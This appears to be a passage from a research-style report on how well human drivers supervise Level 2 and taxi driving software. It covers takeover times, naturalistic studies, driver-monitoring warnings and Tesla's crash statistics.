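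The 85% catch rate in Wang and colleagues' study is higher than the Swedish result, but it relies on a generous definition of success. The simulator paused as soon as the driver braked or turned the wheel far enough, and the researchers counted the hazard as avoided. On average, the driver did so only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. At 40 mph that leaves about 20 metres, which isn't enough to stop. The 85% is therefore better read as an upper limit on c for these failures than as an estimate.

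The researchers also tested windscreen displays. Showing the car's planned path raised drivers' trust in the car, while highlighting the objects the software had detected raised their awareness of the scene. Drivers who were more aware took over more often. Given how high trust affected the drivers in Sweden, a taxi company choosing between such displays would benefit from checking which of the two effects each one has.

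Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether holding the wheel helps drivers respond to failures. It didn't help in the Swedish experiments, but Lee and colleagues cite a study by Hussain and others in which people with their hands on the wheel reacted faster to silent failures. George and colleagues also found quicker reactions when driver and software steered together than when control switched between them, though they regard their results as preliminary. The type of failure may account for the conflict. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver who is holding the wheel may counter-steer by reflex when the car swerves. That reflex doesn't help when the car fails to slow down. If this explanation is right, requiring taxi drivers to hold the wheel would protect passengers from steering errors more than from missed obstacles.

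### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, had a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. For Level 2 systems alone, the mean was 2.14 seconds. Individual drivers' times will vary more than these group averages.

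Some of the studies compared two conditions within the same experiment, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time, and having closed eyes added 1.19 seconds. Watching or reading something on a fixed screen added only 0.29 seconds, and surrounding traffic added about half a second. People's second takeover was a full second faster than their first. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, although the comparisons included people in their twenties and around 70.

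The time available also had one of the largest effects. Drivers who had longer to respond took 1.35 seconds more on average. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening. Each person did this both while reading a newspaper and while only watching the system, and the times were longer and more variable with the newspaper. According to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the times ran from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph. These drivers had no reason to hurry, and probably looked around and settled into their seats before taking over.

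A driver who took over slowly may have been able to do it faster, and a quick takeover may still be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues point to experiments in which people under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Their averages also omit the worst cases, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time and researchers have left such drivers out of the mean. That method would leave out the Swedish drivers who hit the obstacle without touching the controls.

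### Sixty metres at 40 miles per hour

In the earlier example of a stopped queue, the driver had about two seconds to brake. Similar figures show the effect of a longer delay. A taxi is travelling at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, when a stationary obstacle comes into view 60 metres ahead, and the software does not react. If the driver brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs v²/2a, or about 23 metres, to stop. It also travels 17.9 metres for every second before the driver brakes.

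| Delay before braking | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | Stops after 41 m |
| 1.5 s | Stops after 50 m |
| 2.0 s | Stops after 59 m |
| 2.5 s | Hits the obstacle at 23 mph |
| 3.0 s | Hits the obstacle at 34 mph |
| 3.4 s or more | Hits the obstacle at 40 mph |

To stop in time, the driver must react in just under 2.1 seconds, close to the Level 2 average of 2.14 seconds from Zhang and colleagues. If a driver who could have reacted in 1.5 seconds waits one more second for the software to act, the car collides at 23 mph instead of stopping with ten metres to spare.

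The average reaction time is a poor guide to how often this will happen. Suppose every driver at one company brakes after 1.9 seconds, while at another company nine drivers in ten brake after 1.2 seconds and the tenth after 3. The second company has the better average, about 1.4 seconds, but one in ten of its drivers hits the obstacle at 34 mph, while all of the first company's drivers stop in time.

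Real takeover times are skewed in the same direction, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones. Zhang and colleagues found that in 14 studies reporting both the mean and the median, the mean was about 12% higher. Reaction times commonly follow a lognormal curve. If takeover times do too, with that ratio of mean to median, about 18% of drivers in a group averaging 1.5 seconds would still exceed the limit. The average would have to fall to about three-quarters of a second to bring that share down to 1%.

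The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), about Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, urges designers to consider the range of takeover times as well as the average. The average is still useful, because Zhang and colleagues found in the studies they pooled that groups with a higher mean also tended to have a wider spread. But they warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their figures cannot show how much time is safe.

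### Which way the experiments mislead

Defenders of human supervision can fairly object that none of these experiments took place in traffic. Some of the differences between an experiment and a working taxi support their case, but others weaken it.

Simulators and inflatable cars carry no real danger. Zhang and colleagues note that people who feel safe may be in less of a hurry, which would make takeovers slower in experiments than on real roads. In the second Swedish experiment, two of the five people who hit the bag had actively decided not to intervene, and some pointed out that a collision in a controlled test would probably be harmless. A driver with a passenger in the back would surely try harder to avoid one. But volunteers know that researchers are watching them, and many must suspect that something will happen, which should make them more alert than a driver on an ordinary trip.

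Most participants are also new to the system. They may fumble with the controls, and they may miss failures that an experienced supervisor would anticipate, because they haven't learned where the software tends to go wrong. But they have had little time to grow complacent. If half an hour of good driving by the car persuaded some of the Volvo employees that it didn't need them to intervene, several months could persuade more. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how well taxi drivers handle software mistakes they have seen before and overestimate how well they handle new ones.

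The frequency of failures is a more serious problem, and it makes the supervisor look better in nearly every experiment. Someone who has met five failures in ten minutes expects a sixth. People are one second faster on their second takeover, which in the example above is the difference between stopping and hitting the obstacle. But experiencing one failure doesn't necessarily prepare a driver for a different one. In the second Swedish experiment, the car drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before the bag appeared, and 6 of the 16 drivers did not steer it back. Even after that drift, 5 of the 16 hit the bag.

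Takeover requests also make supervising drivers look more capable in experiments than they are. In the experiments where Zhang and colleagues could compare takeovers with and without a request, the request shortened the takeover by 0.58 seconds. More importantly, a driver who gets a request does not have to notice the problem unaided. Level 2 cars do not reliably give one. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes two real crashes with Level 2 systems in which the car issued neither a warning nor a request. In one of them, in December 2022, the car ran into the back of an engineering vehicle at roadworks on a well-lit urban expressway. Volunteers in studies with requests are often busy with another task, whereas a supervising driver is supposed to be watching the road. Their takeover times may therefore be too long for Level 2, but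 these studies still do not show whether a driver would notice a failure without a request.

One bias in these experiments clearly makes supervisors look worse than they are. Researchers choose failures that leave the driver only a few seconds to react, because they learn little from a hazard that everyone avoids. The Volvo in the later Swedish experiments also did not respond to the obstacle, whereas a car on sale might have braked at the last moment. Drivers should therefore catch more than 72% of all the mistakes that a taxi's software makes, since these include slow and obvious ones.

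None of these experiments tested people who supervise taxis for a living. Professional supervisors may have better training and know their routes well, but they also sit through whole shifts of uneventful driving. A taxi company could find out whether those advantages outweigh the monotony by bringing its drivers to a track after several months on the job and exposing each of them to one unexpected silent failure. Telling a c of 0.90 from one of 0.95 takes about 200 observations, and therefore about 200 drivers, because each driver can be properly surprised only once. A fleet the size of Tesla's in the Bay Area, with roughly 500 cars, should have enough drivers.

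## Drivers observed on the road, and the systems that watch them

Experiments show how drivers react to staged failures. To study how people supervise the software on ordinary commutes, researchers fit cars with cameras and record volunteers in real traffic for weeks or months, long enough for habits to form. Because dangerous software mistakes are rare, the recordings mostly show where drivers look and what they do with their hands. They seldom show whether a driver would catch a failure that came without warning.

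### A month with a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, ran an early study of this kind with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports on ten volunteers who were given a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds steering. The researchers looked for two signs of inattention, handling electronics and taking both hands off the wheel. Both became more likely the longer people used Pilot Assist, while drivers using adaptive cruise control alone did no worse than when driving manually. Automotive Fleet quotes Reagan as saying that, once they were used to Pilot Assist, the drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel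 as when driving manually.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed these ten drivers again (group A) along with 19 others. The 19 formed two further groups because Volvo had updated the software twice in the meantime. The researchers coded about 139 hours of highway video and counted drivers as distracted when they were using their hands and eyes for something other than driving, such as holding a phone, eating or using the car's screen.

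| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Time distracted when driving manually | Time distracted with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6, then 1.0 | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 5.7%, then 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4, then 0.6 | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 7.4%, then 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0, then 7.9 | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% |

Distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled in groups A and B, as the theory of complacency predicts. But the later figures come from one hour of driving in group A and 36 minutes in group B. Group A's drivers had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that hour, or less than four minutes. The twelvefold figure came from an earlier version of the same recordings. Group B's drivers kept at least one hand on the wheel throughout the second fortnight.

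IIHS wrote in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. For groups A and B, this was true only in the second two weeks. Over the whole month, weighted by hours, group A was distracted about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist and 14% without it, and group B about 11% and 12%.

Group C provides better evidence, with 26 hours of Pilot Assist. From the start, its drivers were distracted for about a third of that time, nearly twice as much as when they drove manually. The published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that they came to trust the system sooner because they drove so much on highways, where it works well. But the researchers had also emphasised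 the system's benefits when training group C, whereas they had taught groups A and B mainly about its limits. A taxi company writing its own training course would want to know which explanation is right, but nine drivers are too few to separate them.

### Long glances and timely takeovers

Another MIT study, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando et al., 2021), used recordings of 290 moments when drivers on highways switched off Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, in non-critical situations. Drivers' glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than without it. Drivers most often glanced down or at the centre of the dashboard for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of these glances lasted more than two seconds. In the earlier example of an obstacle 60 metres ahead at 40 mph, a two-second glance at the wrong moment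 would use up almost all the time the driver has to start braking.

This change in behaviour may not take weeks to develop. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners and found more glances down and at the centre of the dashboard immediately after they switched Autopilot on, along with more hands-free driving. Some of what looks like growing complacency may therefore be drivers using the freedom the system gives them.

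Fridman and colleagues (2019) reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. They reviewed 18,928 instances of Autopilot being switched off and identified 8,729 "tricky situations". Several reviewers judged that the driver had responded in time in every one. Rei's summary in *MIT Study* gives slightly different totals and breaks down the responses. Drivers acted before the problem developed in about 91% of tricky situations and reacted promptly in 4.5%, and the rest were classed as "other". No driver responded slowly or missed the problem.

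These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Morando and colleagues timed glances, mostly in calm conditions, while Fridman and colleagues judged what drivers did once there was something to respond to. Fridman's team used the term functional vigilance for the ability to notice critical signals and to choose when and where to let Autopilot drive. Glance times don't directly measure either ability. Someone can look at the dashboard for three seconds on an empty stretch of highway and still look up well before the next junction.

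But drivers could get a perfect score on tricky situations and still miss some silent failures. The researchers began with occasions when Autopilot was switched off, so their sample would leave out a driver who overlooked a hazard, was lucky and never switched it off. The drivers also covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot and met a tricky situation every 13 miles, which is far too often for most of the situations to have been dangerous. If the software made one mistake every 50,000 miles that would cause a crash unless the driver caught it, as in the invented example, the recordings would contain about two such mistakes. A driver who catches only 85% of them would have a good chance of catching both.

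The choice of drivers probably helped too. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* points out that the long-term participants were Tesla owners who volunteered, partly through online forums for enthusiasts, and that MIT screened and trained the people to whom it lent cars. Its writer acknowledges having previously quarrelled with Fridman, but the objection holds, because an owner who wants Autopilot to look good has a reason to drive carefully on camera.

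Fridman's team suggested that drivers stayed vigilant because they had learned where Autopilot struggled, and because it struggled often enough to stop them trusting it too much. One commenter on Rei's summary, who claimed to have been a participant, described knowing that Autopilot had trouble just over the crest of a hill. The team's explanations matter more for taxis than the result itself because, if they are right, vigilance depended on the software's flaws, and drivers of better software have less reason to stay vigilant.

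### Hands-free systems and city streets

The American motoring organisation AAA (2025) tested several current driver-assistance systems and logged 533 notable events, such as a system failing to respond properly when another car cut in. Drivers intervened in 451 of them. Systems that require hands on the wheel had a notable event every 2.3 miles on average, and hands-free systems every 7.2 miles. The cars averaged only about 21 mph, so these figures describe slow traffic. Even drivers using hands-free systems had something to deal with about every 20 minutes, which leaves little time for complacency to build up. Tesla's taxis seem, from passengers' accounts, to need help less often, so their drivers may get less practice.

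*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, November 2026) presents the largest public collection of real takeovers, with 16,446 clips from 364 drivers in 99 car models, on city streets and faster roads. Wang and Zhou removed planned manoeuvres such as turns and stops at red lights, which left 6,206 takeovers. In about two-thirds of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver started doing so before the system switched off.

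They then examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They measured time to collision, the seconds left before impact if neither vehicle changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, time to collision was lowest in the five seconds after the system switched off rather than the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

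Some of this narrowing is unavoidable, because Wang and Zhou selected cars that were still closing in and brakes take time to work, so it doesn't show that the drivers were late. The narrowing does explain why a quick takeover time is not enough. An experiment that stops timing when the driver first touches the brake misses the next second or so, when the danger is still growing. Like Fridman's recordings, the clips leave out drivers who never took over.

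Tesla has published far more data about Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also works on city streets. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its application for European approval, examined 513 million lane changes that the software made in North America between October and early December 2025. In 2.5% of them, or about 13 million, the car had warned the driver to look at the road or hold the wheel within the previous seven seconds. Tesla regards this as evidence of high attentiveness, but the percentage would fall if Tesla made the warning harder to trigger, even if drivers paid no more attention than before.

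The same document compares eye movements in 28,307 lane changes by Tesla's test drivers in Europe, some made by hand and some by the software. Before a lane change to the left, about 92% of drivers using the software and about 91% of those steering themselves had made at least one relevant check, which Tesla defined to include looks at the mirrors, the side windows and the car's central screen. To the right, the figures were about 92% and 81%. Tesla concludes that supervising improves awareness. These results should interest taxi companies, because the people tested were trained professionals. But the central screen shows what the software has detected, so a driver who checks only the screen may miss a motorcyclist that the software failed to detect.

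Tesla also found that its monitoring system detected signs of fatigue on highways a third as often with the software on, at 0.44 events per 1,000 miles compared with 1.34 with it off. Less tiring driving would be an advantage over a long shift. But Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data do not control for time of day, and drowsiness depends heavily on the hour. If owners use the software mostly on daytime trips, it would appear to prevent fatigue even if it had no effect.

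### What owners believe

Surveys can reach many more people than cameras can, but they record what people say about their driving. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, questioned 604 people who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating the system as self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on.

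Mueller and her co-authors accept that the differences between brands could come from the systems' design or from who buys them. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads and the version of ProPILOT Assist in the survey did not, which may have shaped what owners expected. But people who want a car to drive itself may also be more likely to choose Super Cruise. Owners who said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving may not actually do so, and most of the people surveyed said they found the warnings helpful. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* first announced the results in October 2022, so the answers describe older software than today's taxis use.

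A later IIHS survey, *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), asked 1,260 owners what they would do in particular situations. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver makes a small steering correction, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop steering. The owners watched a video of their type of car passing a trailer that had been weaving in and out of its lane. Those whose systems allowed corrections were 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Each pair of brands included one hands-free system, so the difference is not simply between hands-free cars and the rest.

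Mueller suggests that drivers hesitate to intervene when they will then have to switch the system back on. Most owners in both groups thought their system stayed on, which suggests they had picked up the habit without noticing the reason. A taxi driver who has to keep the ride smooth probably has even more reason to hesitate.

The most recent survey, *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026), covers US drivers in general. It found that their preferences had moved towards Level 2 while their comfort with robotaxis had declined. Malfunctions were their most common worry. People who prefer Level 2 because they can correct its mistakes are relying on the same supervision that the recordings give reason to doubt.

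### How the car checks its driver

Makers of Level 2 systems know that drivers stop paying attention, so they build in driver monitoring. Older versions measure torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor registers no force for a while, the car assumes that nobody is holding the wheel and begins a series of warnings. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, documented the stages in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 running Autopilot:

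| Stage | Warning | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grey icon of hands on a wheel, written instruction and flashing blue light; no sound | Keeps driving |
| 2 | Icon turns red, light flashes faster, one short tone | Keeps driving |
| 3 | Two short tones | Keeps driving |
| 4 | Large red icon and continuous tone | Slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip |

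The warnings start gently to avoid annoying or startling people, but this makes the sequence take longer. When a driver did not respond to the first stage, the whole sequence lasted 18 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 60 mph to travel about 1,600 feet. The longest sequence lasted 38 seconds.

Newer systems use a camera that faces the driver. Tesla's software uses the driver's eyes, head position and other cues to estimate where they are looking, and the car still measures torque on the steering wheel. If the driver keeps looking away, the warnings escalate to an instruction to take over immediately, and if the driver doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop. GM's *How hands-free driving tech is shaping safer driving habits* describes a message telling drivers to keep their eyes on the road, accompanied by seat vibrations or chimes.

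Cameras are an improvement because the torque sensor was unreliable even at detecting whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. In about half the cases where Mueller and colleagues saw only the first warning, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to register. The same was true at the start of eight of the nine lockout sequences in which the video showed the driver's hands.

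Even a perfect camera measures only where the eyes are pointing, and Mueller and colleagues note that no system on the market can detect what a driver is thinking. In the final two seconds of the Swedish track experiment, a camera would have shown that nearly all the drivers who crashed were looking at the road.

### Drivers learn the rules of the warning system

Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system as each drove the Tesla for a month. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Only 72 of these went past the first stage, and 16 ended in a lockout.

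Over the month, drivers learned roughly how long they could ignore the road before the car's warnings became unpleasant. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first-stage warnings rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Video showed that, around the time of the first-stage warnings, the share of time drivers spent with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. They also looked away more and did more things unrelated to driving. A manufacturer looking only at the fall in escalated warnings might wrongly conclude that its drivers had become more attentive.

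It is harder to say whether this made them less safe. IIHS points out that long lapses of attention are known to be more dangerous than short ones, so replacing a few long lapses with many short ones could help. But the attentive periods between lapses may become too brief to be useful. A driver who looks up for two seconds in response to a warning may not have time to work out what the traffic is doing.

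The study also had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and used software from 2021 and 2022, before Tesla changed Autopilot's warnings in its 2023 recall. The exact rates will not apply to a car with a camera that monitors the driver's gaze, but the general lesson probably will, because a driver can learn the limits of that system in much the same way.

Drivers also defeat monitoring on purpose. Some regular users in the survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli admitted trying to get round the safeguards, so a record without warnings does not always mean the driver was watching the road.

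IIHS now rates safeguards against this kind of behaviour. Under its criteria, a good system checks the driver's eyes and hands, escalates its warnings quickly, locks out a driver who does not respond, and lets the driver share the steering. In its first ratings, published in March 2024, IIHS judged 11 of 14 systems poor, including Tesla's Autopilot and the version of Full Self-Driving then on sale. Only one, from Lexus, was acceptable, and none was good. Tesla has since changed its monitoring. The ratings assess the design of the safeguards, not how many failures drivers catch.

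The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is also interested in whether monitoring works. PRIA's *NHTSA Probes Eye-Tracking Tech in Level 2 Driver Assist Systems* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the agency asked for public comments on a proposed one-time study of driver monitoring in Level 2 cars, as it had to do before it could get approval to collect the data. The study would be most useful if it checked whether drivers the camera rates as attentive respond better when something goes wrong.

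### Phones at the wheel

Earlier versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software required drivers to move the wheel regularly, while the current one uses the cabin camera to judge whether the driver is monitoring the road, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). In December 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that the newest version would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic.

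This makes the car more tolerant, but texting at the wheel is still illegal in California when the software is in control, as TechSpot notes, and most other states ban it too. An owner who takes the lack of a warning as permission could be fined and is less able to take over. At 40 mph, the car travels another 24 metres during the delay that the experiments found when drivers were holding a phone or other device.

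One argument for fewer warnings is that people who want to read a message may switch the software off to stop the warnings, then read the message while driving themselves, which is surely worse. Allowing a quick look at a phone on an empty road might prevent this.

Letting drivers look away when traffic allows is difficult because the car has to judge the traffic from its own view of the road. If it has failed to detect a stopped lorry, it will also treat the road as clear enough for the driver to text. The driver is then looking at a phone when the car fails without warning, which is the kind of failure supervision is meant to catch.

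In Europe, Tesla has also asked for exemptions from the UN rules on driver assistance. One would let the car skip requests to hold the wheel as long as the camera can see the driver. Another would let it start manoeuvres such as lane changes even when it has detected driver distraction or has just issued a warning. Tesla argues that distraction before lane changes is rare and that collisions during them are rarer still. The car could instead wait a few seconds until the driver looks up, which should seldom be an inconvenience if distraction is as rare as Tesla says.

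### From private owners to paid drivers

Nearly all of these recordings show private drivers, mostly volunteers on everyday trips. Taxi company employees work under different conditions, some of which should make them better supervisors.

The clearest advantage is that a company can remove a bad supervisor. In the Tesla study, one of the 14 drivers accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Nobody can take a private owner off the road for such inattention, but a company that reviews its warnings every week would soon find such a driver and could retrain or dismiss them. If a few people cause most of the serious lapses, this could raise a fleet's average c considerably.

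Cameras alone may have less effect on drivers. The volunteers in these studies knew that researchers were filming them, but many still ate, used their phones or took their hands off the wheel. The reader who claimed to have taken part in the MIT study estimated remembering the cameras about 1% of the time. An employer's camera should have more effect because drivers could lose their jobs, provided that someone watches the video.

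Training is no guarantee either. Participants in both IIHS studies had about an hour and a half of individual instruction, far more than most people get when they buy a car. Taxi companies can train their drivers for much longer, but what they teach also matters. Tesla says it trains its European test drivers to use the software with as little human input as possible. That makes sense for measuring the software, but if Tesla taught its taxi drivers the same habit, they would probably intervene later.

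Paid drivers are at a disadvantage because they would spend more hours supervising the software. The average trip in the Volvo study included only 13 minutes of highway driving, less than the half hour in which vigilance declines fastest. A taxi driver's full shift is many times longer than that half hour. The people in the Tesla study each drove about 870 miles with Autopilot in a month, and a taxi averaging 25 mph for eight hours a day would cover that distance in less than a week. A taxi driver could therefore develop in days whatever habits private owners develop over a month.

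Passengers add distractions by asking questions, changing destinations and wanting to be dropped at a particular door. Tesla tells its employees not to chat, which removes some of this distraction but also one of the few things that might keep a bored driver awake. The net effect is unknown, because the IIHS researchers simply counted talking to a passenger as a secondary activity.

Ride-hailing drivers who use the software in their own cars work a taxi driver's hours, need a phone to find their next customer, and have no employer checking where they look. TechSpot describes a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco who estimates that he relies on Tesla's driver assistance about 95% of the time. His driving score in Uber's app, which tracks things like braking and acceleration, rose from 70% to 98% with the car's help. The higher score shows that his passengers are getting smoother rides,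 but he could get the same score without watching the road, as long as the software made no mistakes.

Companies with their own fleets could fill much of this gap from data they already have. Tesla recorded its European test drivers' gaze ten times a second, and its taxis have cabin cameras too. Tesla could publish how often its Bay Area drivers look away in the first and eighth hours of a shift, and whether those who have supervised for a year look away more than those in their first month. These figures would show whether paid supervisors are also developing the habits seen in private owners, though not how many failures they catch.

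## Crash and insurance statistics for Level 2 cars

Private owners have driven billions of miles with Level 2 systems, so any large effect on safety should show up in crash records. But a fair comparison is hard to make, because owners choose which cars to buy and when to switch the software on.

### Insurance claims and police reports

The most careful independent studies come from IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which receives claims data from the insurers of about 85% of private passenger vehicles in the US. In 2021 HLDI compared claims for cars of the same models with different equipment. The cars were Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019, some with ProPILOT Assist, and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, some with a Level 2 system called Driving Assistant Plus.

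In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) studied the same cars using police crash reports from 17 states. She estimated their mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for the driver's age and gender. She counted only crashes that a Level 2 system might prevent, in which the car hit the vehicle ahead or unintentionally left its lane.

For the Rogue, IIHS (2024) gives these differences from cars with none of the equipment:

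| Equipment | Claims for damage to other people's property | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking with collision warning | 8% lower | 49% lower |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | No further reduction | 54% lower |
| The same, plus lane centring (ProPILOT Assist) | No further reduction | 62% lower |

Emergency braking accounts for most of the benefit. Its effect looks much smaller in the insurance claims because they include every kind of low-speed scrape, while Cicchino looked only at the crashes that emergency braking is meant to prevent.

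Cicchino doubted that the 62% figure showed an extra benefit from Level 2. ProPILOT's apparent advantage was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only when the car is following another vehicle. The differences between cars were greatest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good headlights. Cicchino concluded that the headlights, or something else about these cars and their drivers, probably caused the difference.

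Damage claims for BMWs were 13% lower with emergency braking and 25% lower when the car also had adaptive cruise control, but Driving Assistant Plus brought no significant further reduction. The larger reduction may not be due to cruise control, because BMW paired it with a better emergency braking system that used a camera as well as radar. Cicchino found no significant effect of Driving Assistant Plus on lane departures either.

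IIHS now calls partial automation a convenience feature. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but these studies could easily miss a modest benefit or a modest harm, because they show which cars had a Level 2 system but not whether it was on when the car crashed. If owners used the system for a fifth of their highway miles, and it prevented a quarter of rear-end crashes during those miles, rear-end crashes on highways would fall by only 5%. Still, although IIHS filmed distracted drivers in Level 2 cars, it has not found a visible rise in crashes among the models it studied.

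Other independent studies had broadly similar results. Cicchino cites a study by Leslie and others that found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise. In a more favourable study by LeBlanc and others, Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions, though hard braking is only an indirect sign of danger.

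The IIHS studies cover cars that are now at least seven years old, with systems designed for highways. Tesla's Full Self-Driving also handles city streets, and almost all the evidence that it is safe comes from Tesla's own figures.

### Tesla's safety report

In October 2025, Tesla (2025) told California's regulator that drivers using its Autopilot technology, including Full Self-Driving, had one crash every 6.36 million miles. It gave the US average as one every 702,000 miles, which makes Tesla's drivers look about nine times safer. Tesla used these figures to argue against restricting Level 2 systems in taxis.

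The filing also cited HLDI research in which all five driver-assistance technologies studied were associated with fewer crashes and claims: emergency braking, pedestrian detection, lane departure warning, blind spot detection and automatic braking in reverse. None of these is a Level 2 system, and HLDI's research on Level 2 systems found little benefit.

Two weeks later Tesla changed its method to exclude Autopilot, which drivers use mainly on highways. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports the new result for North America, 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles, or one every 5.1 million miles. Tesla compared this with a US average of one every 699,000 miles and advertised seven times fewer major collisions.

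A major collision, in Tesla's count, is broadly one severe enough to set off an airbag. Tesla attributes it to Full Self-Driving if the software was on at impact or during the five seconds before. In 2026 Tesla updated the figures to one major collision every 5.3 million miles with the software on and one every 660,000 for the average US driver. That is a factor of eight, but the factor shrinks when the comparison is fairer:

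| Comparison group | How many times farther Teslas go between major collisions with the software on |
|---|---|
| Average US vehicle, by Tesla's method | 8 |
| Average US vehicle, counting only airbag crashes | About 2.7 |
| Manually driven Teslas with modern safety features | 2.4 |
| The same Teslas on the same class of non-highway road | 1.7 to 3.2 |

### Testing the comparison

The largest correction concerns airbags. A Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026) found that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the older tenfold claim for Reuters using airbag crashes for both Tesla and the federal figures, and got a factor of about three. Two other researchers checked his calculation. Tesla still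 uses tow-away crashes for comparison, so the second row of the table shows its current factor divided by three.

Tesla defends the choice by saying that, of the three federal databases it considered, the one on towed vehicles best matches the severity of its major collisions. It also points out that many crashes go unreported to the police, which makes US drivers look safer on average than they are. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why Tesla didn't use the airbag figures in the same database. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

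Vehicle age also distorts the comparison. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and carmakers have added many safety features in the years between. The effect could be large. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports Tesla data showing that manually driven Teslas with features such as emergency braking went about 2.2 million miles between major collisions, while older Teslas without them went 855,000. This 2.6-fold gap is larger than the one between Full Self-Driving and the newer manually driven cars.

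Tesla regards the comparison with its own manually driven cars as the most direct and valid one, and it is clearly better because the cars are similar and the same sensors record crashes in both groups. Two US senators warn in a letter to NHTSA that Tesla may receive no data from a crash that destroys the car's communications (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Such gaps could make Teslas look safer than other makes, but they should affect manually driven Teslas as well, so this comparison partly avoids the problem.

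The drivers may still differ. People who pay for Full Self-Driving could be older or more cautious than other Tesla owners, and a teenager who borrows the car may be less likely to use it. In its studies for European regulators, Tesla sorts collisions by road type, period and whether the software was on, but not by driver. Cicchino adjusted for drivers' age and gender even when comparing Nissans with other Nissans.

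Differences in road type are easier to correct for. According to Cicchino, US interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes, so their crash rate was about a third of the rate elsewhere. Tesla reports that highways made up 63% of miles driven with Full Self-Driving in 2025, compared with 46% of manual miles in cars with modern safety features. If the crash rate on highways is a third of the rate on other roads, cars using the software would go about 20% farther between crashes than manually driven ones, even if the software had no effect on safety.

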